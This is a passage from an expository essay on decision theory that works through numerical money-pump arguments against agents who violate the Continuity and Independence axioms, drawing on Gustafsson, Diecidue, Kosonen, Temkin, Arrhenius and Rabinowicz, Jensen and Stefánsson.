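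In one example, an agent has $10,000 in the bank. A certain gain of x dollars is worth ln(x + 10,000) − ln(10,000) to the agent, and the same sum is worth 5 per cent less as a prize in a gamble. A sure $1 million is therefore worth 4.62, but a gamble between $1 million and nothing is worth less than 4.39, however likely the agent is to win.

This violates Continuity in the pessimist form. A sure $900,000 is worth 4.51, so the agent prefers it to every gamble between $1 million and nothing, even though it would rather have a sure $1 million.

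The agent also violates Independence, in a pattern known as the Allais paradox. It prefers a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, worth 0.59, to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, worth 0.48. Suppose we replace an 89 per cent chance of nothing in each option with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million. The second option becomes a sure $1 million, worth 4.62, while the first still has a 1 per cent chance of paying nothing and is worth 4.49. The agent now prefers the second option, although we made the same change to both. People's preferences often switch this way in experiments.

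Gustafsson has a separate pump for the Allais pattern, but his Independence Money Pump is enough with these numbers. Suppose the agent has $1 million, and there is an 11 per cent chance that an exploiter will offer to swap the money for a gamble with a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 5.37 to the agent, so it would accept. Before it knows whether the offer will come, it therefore faces the risky option, which is worth 4.49. If it pays $100,000 to rule out the offer, it has a sure $900,000, which is worth 4.51. So it pays $100,000 to avoid an 11 per cent chance of an offer that it could have refused.

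The exploiter can also make money from this agent with a single trade. Stochastic dominance is the principle that replacing a prize in a lottery with a better one improves the lottery. Diecidue and colleagues prove that an agent in their model satisfies this principle only if it is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. For instance, suppose the agent has a ticket that pays $1 million with 99 per cent probability and $1.1 million otherwise. The agent values the ticket at 4.39 and a sure $850,000 at 4.45, so it will trade the ticket for the $850,000. It loses at least $150,000 whatever the ticket would have paid.

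People who enjoy gambling can make the opposite mistake. Diecidue and colleagues mention roulette players who bet the same amount on odd and on even. The bets cancel out unless the ball lands on zero, which counts as neither, and then the player loses both. If gambling gives someone a dollar's worth of pleasure, betting $5 on each is worth 1 − 10/37, or about 73 cents, so they will play. They can lose $10 or break even but can't win, which makes this a weak Dutch book in the sense described earlier.

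Most people would surely keep a ticket that pays at least $1 million rather than sell it for less. Diecidue and colleagues agree that people may follow the model only when neither option is obviously better. But such people may have cyclic preferences. They would choose a sure $1 million over the risky Allais option, worth 4.49 in the model, and that option over the ticket, worth 4.39. Yet they would choose the ticket over a sure $1 million because they see that it never pays less. This last choice avoids a violation of stochastic dominance but violates Transitivity, so the dean's pump works on them.

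### Ignoring small probabilities

Some philosophers think we should treat very small probabilities as zero, because otherwise a tiny chance of an enormous payoff can determine what we do. Kosonen (2024) shows in *Probability discounting and money pumps* that this policy violates both Independence and Continuity, and that people who follow it are exploitable as a result.

Suppose an agent ignores any outcome with a probability below 1 per cent and otherwise values lotteries by their average payoff. It values a 1 per cent chance of $1,000 at $10, so it prefers this to a sure $5, which it prefers to nothing. Mixing the 1 per cent chance with any chance of nothing lowers the probability of winning below 1 per cent, so the agent ignores the prize. It therefore prefers the sure $5 to every such mixture, which violates Continuity.

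Suppose this agent has a 0.9999 per cent chance of $1,000. Because it ignores tiny probabilities, it values this chance at nothing and will pay $9 to raise it to 1 per cent. The increase is one in a million, which is worth a tenth of a cent on average. The agent still gets something for its money, so this is only limit exploitation.

We could change the policy so that the agent also ignores a probability of exactly 1 per cent. This avoids the violation just described, because any chance above 1 per cent can shrink slightly and stay above it. But the agent would still violate Mixture Continuity, for the same reason as the gambler who cares only whether the chance of winning is above one half.

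The policy also makes the agent ignore prizes it is unlikely to win. Suppose two tickets each give a 50 per cent chance of $100. One also gives a 0.5 per cent chance of $1 million, and the other gives the same chance of $999,999. The agent is indifferent between the tickets. It could use the larger prizes to break ties, but then it would violate Continuity again. Mixing the better ticket with any chance of winning nothing lowers the chance of the $100, so the agent would prefer the other ticket to every such mixture.

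Violating Independence leads to a sure loss. The agent prefers a coin flip for $300, worth $150, to a sure $100. When it has only a 1.5 per cent chance of getting either, its preference reverses, because it values a 1.5 per cent chance of $100 at $1.50 but ignores the 0.75 per cent chance of $300 that the coin flip now offers.

Suppose the agent has a ticket with a 1.5 per cent chance of paying $100. If the ticket wins, an exploiter will offer the coin flip in exchange for the $100. The agent would accept, because by then it would have a 50 per cent chance of winning the $300. It foresees this, so it now considers the ticket worthless. It will therefore pay $1 to prevent the offer, since the ticket less $1 is worth 50 cents. It could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both offers.

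The agent could save its dollar by resolute choice, but this can also require it to do something much stranger than refuse a coin flip. Suppose it has a ticket with a 98 per cent chance of paying $100. Otherwise, the ticket leads to a second draw, with a 60 per cent chance of $100 and a 40 per cent chance of losing $1 million. The overall chance of losing $1 million is 0.8 per cent, which the agent ignores, so it values the ticket at $99.20.

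The exploiter promises that, if there is a second draw, the agent can cancel it for free and take nothing. Because the agent would certainly cancel, the promise reduces the ticket's current value to $98. The agent therefore pays $1 to have the promise withdrawn, which leaves it with $98.20. It could avoid paying through resolute choice, but it would then have to go through with the second draw despite a 40 per cent chance of losing $1 million and the option to cancel for free.

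### Whether the premium reflects something real

These pumps all work only if we have described the outcomes correctly. Someone who pays extra for certainty could reply that certainty gives them something we have left out, such as relief from worry.

Armstrong gives an example in the comments on *Money pumping*. Tomorrow you will get either a huge cake or a video game. You have no fridge and no games console, and you can buy them only today. If you know which present is coming, you can buy only what you need, but if a coin flip will decide, you have to buy both. You might therefore prefer either present for certain to a coin flip between them. If the outcomes include what you had to buy, this preference violates none of the axioms.

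Diecidue and colleagues make a similar point about transaction costs. If someone can collect a sure payment immediately but must sign a contract to take part in a gamble, a premium on certainty could be reasonable.

Feelings can be part of an outcome too. Suppose the agent with the upward spike enjoys the suspense of a fair coin flip, and this enjoyment is worth 3. A with suspense is then worth 11, and B with suspense is worth 13. The even mixture is an even chance of these two outcomes, so it is worth 12, and the agent no longer violates Independence.

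This description also changes what happens in the Independence Money Pump. If the agent knows that it would swap A for B after the flip, the coin doesn't decide anything, so there is no suspense. By paying $1 to prevent the swap, the agent gets a coin flip that matters. It couldn't have had this for free, because it can't be in suspense about a result it knows it would reverse. The agent hasn't been exploited, because it got something for its $1.

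Armstrong recognises that money pumps can be ambiguous in this way. If uncertainty makes people nervous, someone who charges them to remove it may be pumping them or providing a service. He says that most people think at the time that they are getting a service but feel afterwards that they were pumped, especially if it happens repeatedly. Their regret doesn't show that their preferences were irrational. Someone who satisfies all four axioms might pay a neighbour to stop playing the drums and resent it if the neighbour started again the next day.

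But we can't allow people to redescribe outcomes however they like. If we did, the candidate with cyclic preferences could say that the full professorship is a different outcome when the alternative is the assistant post, and there would be no cycle. Gustafsson points out that, without limits on redescription, the axioms would be compatible with any sequence of choices. He proposes that we treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires us to be indifferent between them.

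Under this rule, suspense and worry can count as differences between outcomes, since it is reasonable to care about them. It is much harder to see why someone should care, for its own sake, that the probability of a prize was exactly one half if this did not affect anything they felt or received. Gustafsson acknowledges that such a restriction goes beyond a purely formal theory of decision. We have to decide what is reasonable to care about before we can say whether the agent with the spike has been exploited.

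We can also check whether a proposed explanation fits the agent's preferences. In the bank account example, a gamble's prizes lose 5 per cent of their value whether the agent's chance of winning is 50 per cent or 99.9999 per cent. Worry is a poor explanation for this, because most people would worry much less about a one-in-a-million risk than about a coin flip. The cost of signing a contract wouldn't depend on the risk, but it wouldn't normally rise with the size of the prize, as the loss does here.

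Ignoring small probabilities in this way is harder to defend. Diecidue and colleagues suggest that people may want to make their plans and then stop thinking about small, uncertain gains. The effort this saves could explain why someone would ignore a 0.75 per cent chance of $300, but not why they would ignore a 0.8 per cent chance of losing $1 million, or would pay $9 to raise their chance of winning $1,000 by one in a million.

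## What a continuous approximation preserves

In the comments on *Money pumping*, Armstrong argued that rejecting Continuity rarely makes much practical difference, because people who reject it usually have a particular discontinuous theory in mind, and there is generally a continuous theory that "looks exactly the same in virtually all circumstances". Even if this is right, studying a continuous agent that behaves almost identically may not show whether a discontinuous agent is exploitable, because an exploiter can choose the rare circumstances in which the two agents differ.

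### A tent in place of a spike

Armstrong's suggestion for the agent with an isolated jump was to replace the jump with a narrow spike around the same probability. Take the agent for whom A is worth 8, B is worth 10, and a lottery between them gets a bonus of 3 if the chances are exactly even. Suppose the bonus is still 3 at even odds, but now falls in a straight line on either side and reaches zero at a distance of 0.01. If p is the chance of getting A, a lottery with p between 0.49 and 0.51 is worth

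10 − 2p + 3 × (1 − |p − 0.5| / 0.01),

and any other lottery between A and B is worth 10 − 2p. On a graph, the bonus looks like a tent.

| Chance of A | Bonus | Value of the lottery | Better than B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.490 | 0 | 9.02 | No |
| 0.496 | 1.8 | 10.81 | Yes |
| 0.500 | 3 | 12 | Yes |
| 0.504 | 1.8 | 10.79 | Yes |
| 0.507 | 0.9 | 9.89 | No |
| 0.510 | 0 | 8.98 | No |

The lottery is better than B whenever p is within about 0.0066 of one half.

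The tent restores Continuity. The original agent violated it because any further chance of A removed the whole bonus, whereas the new agent loses only part of the bonus. If the new agent gets the even lottery with probability 0.99 and A otherwise, its overall chance of A is 0.505, which is worth 10.49, more than B. In general, the value of a mixture now changes continuously with its probabilities, so a small enough chance of something else can't reverse a preference.

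Independence still fails, because the agent prefers B to A but prefers some lotteries between them to B. Both pumps that worked on the original agent therefore work on this one, again assuming that small fees don't affect the bonus. Suppose the agent has B, and an exploiter offers the lottery with a 0.504 chance of A in exchange for B and 50 cents. The lottery is worth 10.29 after the fee, so the agent accepts. If it gets A, it pays another dollar to swap A for B. Either way, it ends up with B again and has lost 50 cents or $1.50. An agent that looks ahead and already has the 0.504 lottery will pay 50 cents to prevent a later offer of B for A, because that offer would leave it with B, which is worth only 10.

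Making the agent continuous has made it easier to exploit, because the exploiter no longer has to set the odds so precisely. A coin with a 0.5001 chance of landing heads is useless against the original agent, but the exploiter can use any coin that gives A with a probability between about 0.4933 and 0.5066 against the new one.

Narrowing the tent shrinks the range of usable odds in proportion. When the bonus reaches zero at a distance of 0.0001, the lottery is better than B only within about 0.00007 of even odds. The tent's height doesn't change, so at exactly even odds the lottery is still worth 12, and the agent will pay almost $2 to get it instead of B. As the width shrinks to zero, the bonus remains only at exactly even odds. This gives the original agent, which the exploiter can still pump with a perfectly fair coin.

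For any particular lottery, a narrow enough tent matches the original value. But no tent is close to the original at all odds at once, because the tent gives lotteries just off even odds nearly the full bonus, while the original gives them none. Any continuous curve has this problem, because the original value jumps by 3 and the curve must therefore be off by at least 1.5 somewhere near the jump.

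We could also approximate the original agent by dropping the bonus. This agent values every lottery at 10 − 2p, which matches the original at all odds except one half, whereas every tent differs from the original over a range of odds. But this agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, and nobody can pump it. So two continuous agents can both behave like the original in almost all cases, even though one is exploitable and the other isn't. We can use an approximation to determine whether the original is exploitable only if it makes the same choices when it gets the exploiter's offers, however rare those offers are.

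### One large weight in place of strict priority

The agent that puts survival first uses money only to break ties. We can approximate it with an agent that values every lottery at its expected money minus M times its chance of death, where M is a large number of dollars. The approximating agent satisfies all four axioms.

Suppose the agent chooses from a finite menu on which any two different chances of survival differ by at least one in a million, and expected sums of money differ by at most $1,000. If M is above $1 billion, the agent makes the same choices under the approximation as under the original preferences. With M at $2 billion, for example, an extra one-in-a-million chance of survival is worth $2,000, which is more than any difference in expected money on the menu. When two options have the same chance of survival, M has no effect, and the agent chooses the one with more expected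 money, as it would under the original preferences.

For any finite menu, M is large enough if it exceeds the largest difference in money divided by the smallest difference in survival. If the agent has more than two levels of priority, each level needs its own weight. The three lotteries used earlier to illustrate Stochastic Leximin gave chances of $0, $50 and $100. An ordinary agent with utilities of −72 for $0, −1 for $50 and 0 for $100 values them at −7.5, −7.4 and −7.39, so it ranks them as Stochastic Leximin does.

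No single M works for all lotteries. With M at $2 billion, a one-in-ten-billion risk of death costs the approximating agent only 20 cents, so it will take that risk for a dollar, while the original agent refuses. A larger M only moves the disagreement to smaller risks. A different formula wouldn't help either. As *Beyond Scalar Rewards* notes, we can't map the points of a lexicographically ordered square onto a line and keep them in order, even though the line has just as many points.

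The approximation is still good enough to rule out a sure loss. A finite series of offers and draws involves only finitely many lotteries, so for some M the approximating agent makes all the same choices in it as the original agent. The approximating agent satisfies all four axioms, so those choices can't lead to a sure loss. This is another way to show that the original agent is safe, without tracking each trade's outcome for every result of a draw.

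Limit exploitation is different. Suppose a patient values a cure above any amount of money, and we approximate this preference by valuing the cure at M dollars. The patient then pays $1 for a chance of the cure only if the chance is above 1/M, and $1,000 only if it is above 1,000/M. The seller described earlier offers $1 tickets that start at a one-in-a-million chance and halve it each time, so this patient buys them only while the chance is above 1/M.

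| Value of the cure (M) | Smallest chance worth $1 | Losing tickets bought before the patient stops |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in a billion | 10 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in a trillion | 20 |
| $1 quadrillion | 1 in a quadrillion | 30 |
| Above any amount of money | None | No limit |

Making M a thousand times larger costs the patient only about another $10. To lose $1,000 in this way, the patient would have to value the cure at more than 10^306 dollars. So every finite weight gives some protection, which the original patient lacks entirely.

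Uyanik and Khan quote the statistician Lucien Le Cam's warning that a theorem about a limit is "logically devoid of content" about any single case on the way there. Conversely, a result that holds for every such case may not hold at the limit. Every patient with a finite M eventually refuses to pay, but it doesn't follow that the limiting patient ever does.

### Filling in a step

Armstrong's claim was about discontinuous theories in general, and another commenter doubted that a suitable approximation always exists. The doubt arose from an argument that Continuity requires very little. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. Given the other axioms, the agent's preference between B and a mixture of A and C switches at a single probability of A. On this argument, Continuity requires only that the agent be indifferent at that probability, rather than break the tie by some further consideration.

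*Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (Ghosh, Khan and Uyanık, 2022) gives a lexicographic example with such a tie-breaker. In terms of the patient, let A be a one-half chance of the cure and a sure dollar, B a one-third chance of the cure and no money, and C just the dollar. A mixture that gives A with probability t and C otherwise has a t/2 chance of the cure and a sure dollar. When t is two thirds, the mixture has the same chance of the cure as B, and the dollar breaks the tie in the mixture's favor. The patient isn't indifferent between B and the mixture at any value of t.

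If we instead value the cure at M dollars, the patient is indifferent when t is 2/3 − 2/M. With M at $1 billion, this is two billionths below 2/3. Giving the cure a large dollar value therefore adds the missing point of indifference and hardly changes where the patient switches.

The commenter objected that adding one indifference doesn't remove a step. If the value of a lottery jumps at some probability and stays higher, a single new point in the gap leaves a jump on either side. Filling the gap would require a whole continuous curve, which means choosing new preferences all along it. The commenter thought we couldn't assume that the resulting preferences would be complete and transitive.

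Suppose an agent values lotteries at their average payoff, but adds 30 if the chance of winning $100 is at least one half. A half chance of $100, and otherwise nothing, is worth 80, while any smaller chance is worth less than 50. The agent therefore prefers a sure $55 to every mixture of the half chance with a sure $0, which violates Continuity. Lowering the value of the half chance to 60 doesn't remove the violation, because smaller chances are still worth less than 50 and the agent still prefers the sure $55 to all of them.

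The discontinuity disappears if the bonus ramps up steadily from 0 when the chance of $100 is 0.49 to 30 when the chance is 0.5. A 0.495 chance is then worth 64.5, and the values pass through every number between 49 and 80. This requires a whole curve, as the commenter said, but the agent still ranks every lottery by a single number, so its preferences are complete and transitive.

However, the ramp doesn't restore Independence. With or without the ramp, the agent prefers a half chance of $100, worth 80, to a sure $60. Halving both chances reverses this preference, because a quarter chance of $100 is worth 25 and a half chance of $60 is worth 30.

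The objection is more serious if we try to repair preferences one at a time. The patient prefers any chance of the cure to $1,000, and prefers $1,000 to nothing, so the switching point is at a zero chance of the cure. To add an indifference there, we would have to make the patient indifferent between $1,000 and nothing. If they still preferred $1,000 to $500 and $500 to nothing, their preferences would violate Transitivity, and they would be willing to swap $1,000 for nothing. The original patient would never make that swap, so the repair would make them exploitable in a new way. If we made the same change for every sum of money, Transitivity would hold again, but the patient would no longer care about money. The large weight avoids both problems because it changes all the patient's preferences together.

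### Whether choices can refute Continuity

Suppose an experimenter offers the person in Alchian's example a gamble between two candy bars and death instead of one bar for certain. The person refuses when the chance of survival is 0.99, 0.9999 and 0.999999. These refusals don't refute Continuity, because the person might still accept at 0.9999999. The axiom requires only that some probability below 1 be high enough, and a finite number of refusals can't rule out every such probability. An ordinary agent with a large enough M would have made the same choices, so they are compatible with all four axioms.

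The choices of the agent with the isolated jump can reveal a violation of Independence, so they can refute the four axioms as a group. But no finite set of these choices can refute Continuity by itself, because an agent with a narrow enough tent would make the same choices and satisfy Continuity.

Strict priority for survival, on the other hand, is refuted by a single accepted risk of death for money. In a 1966 passage that Uyanik and Khan quote, Kenneth Arrow observed that people who find it outrageous to risk death for a cent would hardly object if the prize were a billion dollars, although there is no discontinuity between the two amounts. The other three axioms support his point. A billion dollars is a hundred billion steps of one cent, and if no step were worth any risk of death, the whole sum wouldn't be either. So someone who satisfies those axioms and would accept some risk for a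 billion dollars must accept some risk, perhaps extremely small, for at least one of those cents.

Dale (2022), in *The Model Theory of Falsification*, calls a theory falsifiable if some finite set of observations could contradict it. Transitivity is falsifiable, since we can observe someone choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Dale proves that a related axiom, Separability, is not. Separability requires a countable set of options such that, whenever the agent prefers one option to another, some member of the set ranks between them or level with one of them. Together with Completeness and Transitivity, it guarantees a utility function for ranking options that involve no risk.

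Dale shows that adding Separability to any first-order theory of preference never allows us to refute anything new. The axioms of a first-order theory make general claims about options but not about sets of options. If finitely many observations fit such a theory, they also fit a version of it with only countably many options, where the set of all options satisfies Separability. The economist Itzhak Gilboa, whom Dale quotes, concludes that the axiom has no empirical content and is needed only to use a certain mathematical model.

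However, an axiom that we can't refute by itself may still have consequences when combined with others. In *Preference Foundations for Nonexpected Utility*, Köbberling and Wakker (2003) consider this a fundamental problem with continuity assumptions about outcomes and with a related assumption, solvability. Solvability requires that if changing one prize in a gamble can make the gamble either better or worse than some alternative, some prize in between makes the two equally good.

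Their example is a traveller who will be either healthy or ill and may go by plane, boat or bus, or face a long delay. When the traveller is healthy, getting the boat instead of the bus matters more than getting the plane instead of the boat. When they are ill, it matters less. Expected utility theory rules this out if the traveller's utilities are the same in both conditions. But the traveller still satisfies an axiom that only compares exact indifferences, because they are never indifferent between two different plans. If we add solvability to the other axioms, the missing indifferences have to exist, and finitely many choices are enough to refute the whole set of axioms.

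Köbberling and Wakker think their Archimedean axiom is harmless by comparison. It excludes an infinite series of equal improvements that never reaches some better outcome. The patient violates it, because each extra dollar is an equal improvement but no number of dollars is as good as the cure. Köbberling and Wakker say the axiom adds nothing, or only something infinitesimal, to what their other axioms imply about finite data. For an agent that satisfies the other three axioms for lotteries, the Continuity axiom likewise excludes only differences that are infinitely larger than others, by Hausner's theorem.

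Continuity is less harmless when we assume less about the agent. Uyanik and Khan prove that two continuity conditions on mixtures force preferences to be complete and transitive if the agent strictly prefers something to something else, its indifference is transitive, and mixing two lotteries it ranks equally gives a third that it ranks equally with them. Roughly, if the agent could compare some lotteries but not others, its ability to compare would have to stop abruptly as we moved gradually from one group to the other, and continuity doesn't allow that. Observing someone choose in a circle would therefore show that at least one of these assumptions is false, although none of them alone requires strict preferences to be transitive.

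Continuity may be easier to confirm than to refute. In *Independence and indifferent points imply continuity*, Bauch (2024) proves that if there are three possible outcomes and the agent satisfies Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, a single indifference between two different lotteries establishes Continuity. We can draw the lotteries as points in a triangle whose corners are the certain outcomes. If the agent is indifferent between two points, Independence makes it indifferent between any two points on a parallel line. These lines fill the triangle, so the agent's ranking depends only on which line a lottery is on, and a single number can represent that. With four outcomes, we need three equally good lotteries that aren't all on one line, and so on.

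The person in Alchian's example is never indifferent between two different lotteries over two bars, one bar and death, because two such lotteries with the same chance of death and the same chance of two bars are the same lottery. So one real indifference between different lotteries would show that this person satisfies Continuity, provided they satisfy the other axioms. But an experimenter can't easily tell a real indifference from a preference too weak to notice. Bauch also shows that the result depends on Independence, using an agent that ranks lotteries lexicographically but treats all those with exactly a half chance of the top prize as equally good. This agent is indifferent between many different lotteries and still violates Continuity.

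These results support using Continuity to describe people's choices, since assuming it loses little and finite data won't contradict it. They don't show that violating the axiom is irrational. Someone can have a preference that no finite experiment would reveal, and that lack of evidence is no reason for them to give it up.

### Which verdicts carry over

For any finite set of offers, some expected-utility maximiser would choose the same way as an agent that violates only Continuity. A pump that leads to a sure loss is a finite set of offers, so if it worked on this agent, it would also work on an agent that satisfies all four axioms, which is impossible. For the same reason, the agent's choices from a finite set of offers can't refute Continuity.

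If an approximation to the agent with the isolated jump assigns values close enough to the original's for the lotteries in a pump, it will share every strict preference that the pump uses, and the pump will work on it too. Tents of every width meet this condition, but the agent with no bonus doesn't, because it values the even lottery at 9 instead of 12. No expected-utility maximiser could make all the choices in the pump, because those choices violate Independence.

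Limit exploitation depends on what the agent would do at every chance above zero, so conclusions about it don't carry over between a discontinuous agent and its continuous approximation. A patient with a finite M eventually stops paying, but that doesn't defend a patient who puts the cure above any amount of money. Nor can we criticise the patient with a finite M for payments that only the other would make.

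## Rejecting Continuity only for catastrophes

Most people who reject Continuity do so only when the worst outcome is a catastrophe. They would risk losing a dollar for a good enough chance of gaining one, but they wouldn't take any risk of ruin for a dollar. They may still satisfy the other three axioms, and if they do, nobody can lead them to a sure loss. But ruin can be the result of a long series of small losses. Someone who accepts a suitable gamble at every step of the series but still refuses to risk ruin also violates Transitivity or Independence.

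### Temkin's descending sequence

The philosopher Larry Temkin made an argument of this kind in 2001. He imagined a series of outcomes, which we can label A to Z, in which each is slightly worse than the one before. A is very good and Z is a disaster. In his example, the outcomes are yearly incomes that start above $1 million and fall a dollar at a time to zero.

Continuity for easy cases implies that each outcome between the first and the last is exactly as good as some gamble between its two neighbours. For instance, B is as good as some gamble between A and C. By discontinuity for the extreme case, no gamble between A and Z is as good as B, because a slight improvement is never worth a risk of disaster. Temkin argued that we can't combine these two judgements with both Transitivity and substitution, the part of Independence that deals with indifference. Substitution implies that replacing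 a prize in a lottery with an equally good one leaves the lottery equally good.

*Value and Unacceptable Risk* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2005) showed that Temkin's proof was circular. Temkin gave every outcome and lottery a numerical value and assumed that a lottery's value was its expected value. These assumptions already imply Continuity in every case, since any number between two others is a weighted average of them.

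They also gave a proof that avoids the mistake. Suppose there are five outcomes, A to E, and at each step the agent needs a 0.9 chance of the better neighbour to accept a 0.1 chance of the worse one.

1. B is as good as a 0.9 chance of A and a 0.1 chance of C.
2. C is as good as a 0.9 chance of B and a 0.1 chance of D.
3. D is as good as a 0.9 chance of C and a 0.1 chance of E.

By substitution, we can replace D in the second gamble with the third gamble, then replace C in the first gamble with the result. By Transitivity, B is as good as the final lottery.

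| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| A | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| C | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| E | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 |

The agent is therefore willing to swap B for a lottery that gives at best A and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of E. With all 26 outcomes and the same odds at each step, the chance of Z would be one in a trillion trillion. Adding steps makes the risk smaller but never zero.

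Arrhenius and Rabinowicz consider this just as hard to accept as Continuity, though Continuity is about gambles between A and E alone. With the whole of Independence, we can remove the intermediate outcomes too. The odds of 9 to 1 make each gap nine times as large as the one above it, in the ratio 1:9:81:729, so B is as good as a gamble between A and E with a one-in-820 chance of E. In Temkin's example, someone who values every dollar equally would be indifferent between a sure $1,000,000 and a gamble that pays $1,000,001 except for a one-in-1,000,001 chance of paying nothing.

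### Jensen's reply

In 2012 Karsten Klint Jensen proved a stronger result than Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's. He acknowledged that his result isn't quite what Temkin intended, because it uses only the order of the outcomes, whereas Temkin appeals to intuitions about the size of gains and losses. But Jensen argued that Temkin's argument fails anyway, because it relies on two inconsistent conceptions of how value aggregates. Once we separate them, one of the argument's principles looks implausible on each.

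In the income example, losses might simply add up. Falling from $1 million to nothing would then be a million one-dollar losses, which is very large but finite. A small enough chance of it should therefore matter less than a dollar, so there is no reason to refuse every gamble in the extreme case. Ruin might instead be worse than any number of small losses. In that case small losses can't add up to ruin, so at least one step in the series must involve a loss that isn't small, and continuity for easy cases isn't plausible at that step.

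This explains well why each judgement seems right when we consider it separately. But someone who keeps making both still has preferences that violate another axiom.

### Doing without substitution

One might reject substitution, which the Allais paradox already gives people a reason to doubt. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz describe someone who considers a sure $1,000 as good as a 90 per cent chance of $3,000. This person might still prefer a 50 per cent chance of the gamble to a 50 per cent chance of the $1,000, because the $1,000 is no longer certain.

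However, the example is persuasive because the difference between $3,000 and nothing is large. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz have a second proof in which they replace an outcome only with a gamble between its immediate neighbours. In the income series, those neighbours are $2 apart, so the gamble risks little.

They also reach the same conclusion without substitution, by extending continuity for easy cases to lotteries. Some gamble between C and E is as good as D. Since D is slightly worse than C, that gamble is also slightly worse than C. C is slightly worse than B, so, by the extended principle, C is as good as some gamble between B and the first gamble. Repeating this step extends the argument to B.

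Stefánsson replaces substitution with a principle called Downward Trade-Off. He considers an agent that, when there is no risk, wants to maximise a continuous quantity such as lifetime income. Suppose this agent prefers X to Y, and Z is the next outcome below Y. According to the principle, for every probability p strictly between 0 and 1, there is a q strictly between 0 and 1 such that the agent is indifferent between XpY and XqZ. So a higher chance of the good prize can always make up for a slightly worse bad prize.

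The proof is short. Suppose A to E are evenly spaced and the agent goes by averages, which gives us definite numbers.

1. By continuity for easy cases, B is as good as an even chance of A or C.
2. By Downward Trade-Off, that is as good as a 2/3 chance of A and otherwise D.
3. By Downward Trade-Off again, that is as good as a 3/4 chance of A and otherwise E.
4. Since indifference is transitive, B is as good as a 3/4 chance of A and otherwise E.

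The numbers don't matter to the argument, as long as each chance of A is below 1. If E is a catastrophe, the agent is willing to risk it for the small improvement from B to A. (The journal version of Stefánsson's paper states the principle only for three neighbouring outcomes, which doesn't cover step 2 or step 3.)

This shows that the agent will risk the worst outcome to move up by one place. To get the full Continuity axiom, Stefánsson adds Upward Trade-Off, under which a slight improvement in a gamble's good prize can always be offset by a lower chance of winning it, leaving the agent indifferent. For example, C is as good as an even chance of B or D. That gamble is as good as a 2/3 chance of B and otherwise E, which is as good as an even chance of A or E.

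Stefánsson thinks Downward Trade-Off is hard for such an agent to deny, because there is always an outcome only slightly worse than Y, and probabilities can differ by as little as we like. But someone who won't risk a catastrophe will deny it at exactly one point. If D is bearable and E is catastrophic, all the gambles between A and E risk catastrophe and none between A and D do. Stefánsson himself says that we could treat the principle as a condition on the set of outcomes rather than a requirement of rationality. His result is best read as a challenge to say where the catastrophes begin, and why a tiny difference matters so much there.

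### A weaker condition and a pump against it

Stefánsson also looks for a version of Continuity that people who fear catastrophes could accept. He first restricts continuity for easy cases and Downward Trade-Off to cases in which the lowest outcome isn't catastrophic, so the proof stops before it reaches a catastrophe. He then adds Distance Continuity, the condition that a bearable outcome is as good as some gamble between a better outcome and a catastrophe if and only if the better outcome is far enough above the bearable one.

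In his example there are ten outcomes, only the lowest is a catastrophe, and "far enough" means at least seven places. Suppose the outcomes are incomes of $0, $10,000, $20,000 and so on up to $90,000. The agent will accept some risk of getting $0 in order to move from $10,000 to $80,000 or $90,000, or from $20,000 to $90,000, but will accept no such risk for a smaller improvement.

This is probably close to what many people think, since it lets someone who is badly off take risks that someone comfortable would refuse. Stefánsson shows that the conditions are consistent with one another and with Transitivity. These preferences violate Independence, which he doesn't assume and rejects for other reasons.

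Suppose the agent considers a sure $20,000 as good as a coin flip between $90,000 and nothing. It also considers a sure $30,000 as good as a ticket with a 1/7 chance of $90,000 and a 6/7 chance of $20,000. Replacing the $20,000 on the ticket with the coin flip gives a 4/7 chance of $90,000 and a 3/7 chance of nothing. By substitution, this gamble should be as good as $30,000. But $30,000 is only six places below $90,000, so by Distance Continuity no gamble between $90,000 and nothing can be as good as $30,000. Suppose the agent prefers the $30,000 to all such gambles.

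An exploiter can now use the Independence Money Pump. The exploiter tells the agent that if its ticket pays $20,000, the agent may swap the money for the coin flip and a free cup of coffee. The agent would accept because the coffee breaks the tie. It foresees this before the draw and sees that its ticket now carries a 3/7 chance of ruin. As long as the coffee is too minor to change its mind, it would rather pay a small fee to have the offer withdrawn. It has then paid to keep a ticket that it could have kept for free by refusing both offers.

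Gustafsson shows that this works in general. If an agent is indifferent between two prizes but prefers a lottery containing one of them to the same lottery containing the other, we can slightly sour the prize in the preferred lottery. The agent then strictly prefers the other prize, but still prefers the lottery containing the soured one. His argument assumes Completeness and Transitivity. It also assumes that preferences have a margin and that souring a prize makes both the prize and any lottery containing it worse.

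### Giving up Transitivity or the trade-off principle

Suppose instead that the agent accepts every indifference in Stefánsson's proof but still prefers B to the gamble between A and E. It then violates Transitivity. If it has the gamble, it will pay, say, $10 to swap it for B. The exploiter then offers, in turn, the even chance of A or C with a cent added, the 2/3 chance of A or D with another cent, and the original gamble with a third cent. The agent accepts each offer and is back where it started, $9.97 poorer. This is a strong pump, so the exploiter can repeat it. The pump still works in a series with a million steps if the added payments are made much smaller, so that their total stays below what the agent will pay to escape the risk.

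Looking ahead doesn't protect this agent either. Gustafsson's method for a cycle with one indifference also works on this longer chain if the exploiter repeats it for each indifference. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz say that Temkin's article leaves the impression that we should give up Transitivity. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Temkin argues only that we have to abandon some principle that now seems obvious, which might be Transitivity, in his later book *Rethinking the Good*.

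No known pump works on an agent merely because it rejects Downward Trade-Off. The person who puts survival first rejects it at the line between life and death and is safe from sure losses, but this person also rejects continuity for easy cases there. Rejecting Downward Trade-Off doesn't protect an agent that keeps continuity for easy cases at every step, because the five-outcome proof from Arrhenius and Rabinowicz doesn't use that principle. If such an agent refuses the extreme gamble, it must still violate Transitivity or substitution, and an exploiter can pump it either way.

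### A sharp break

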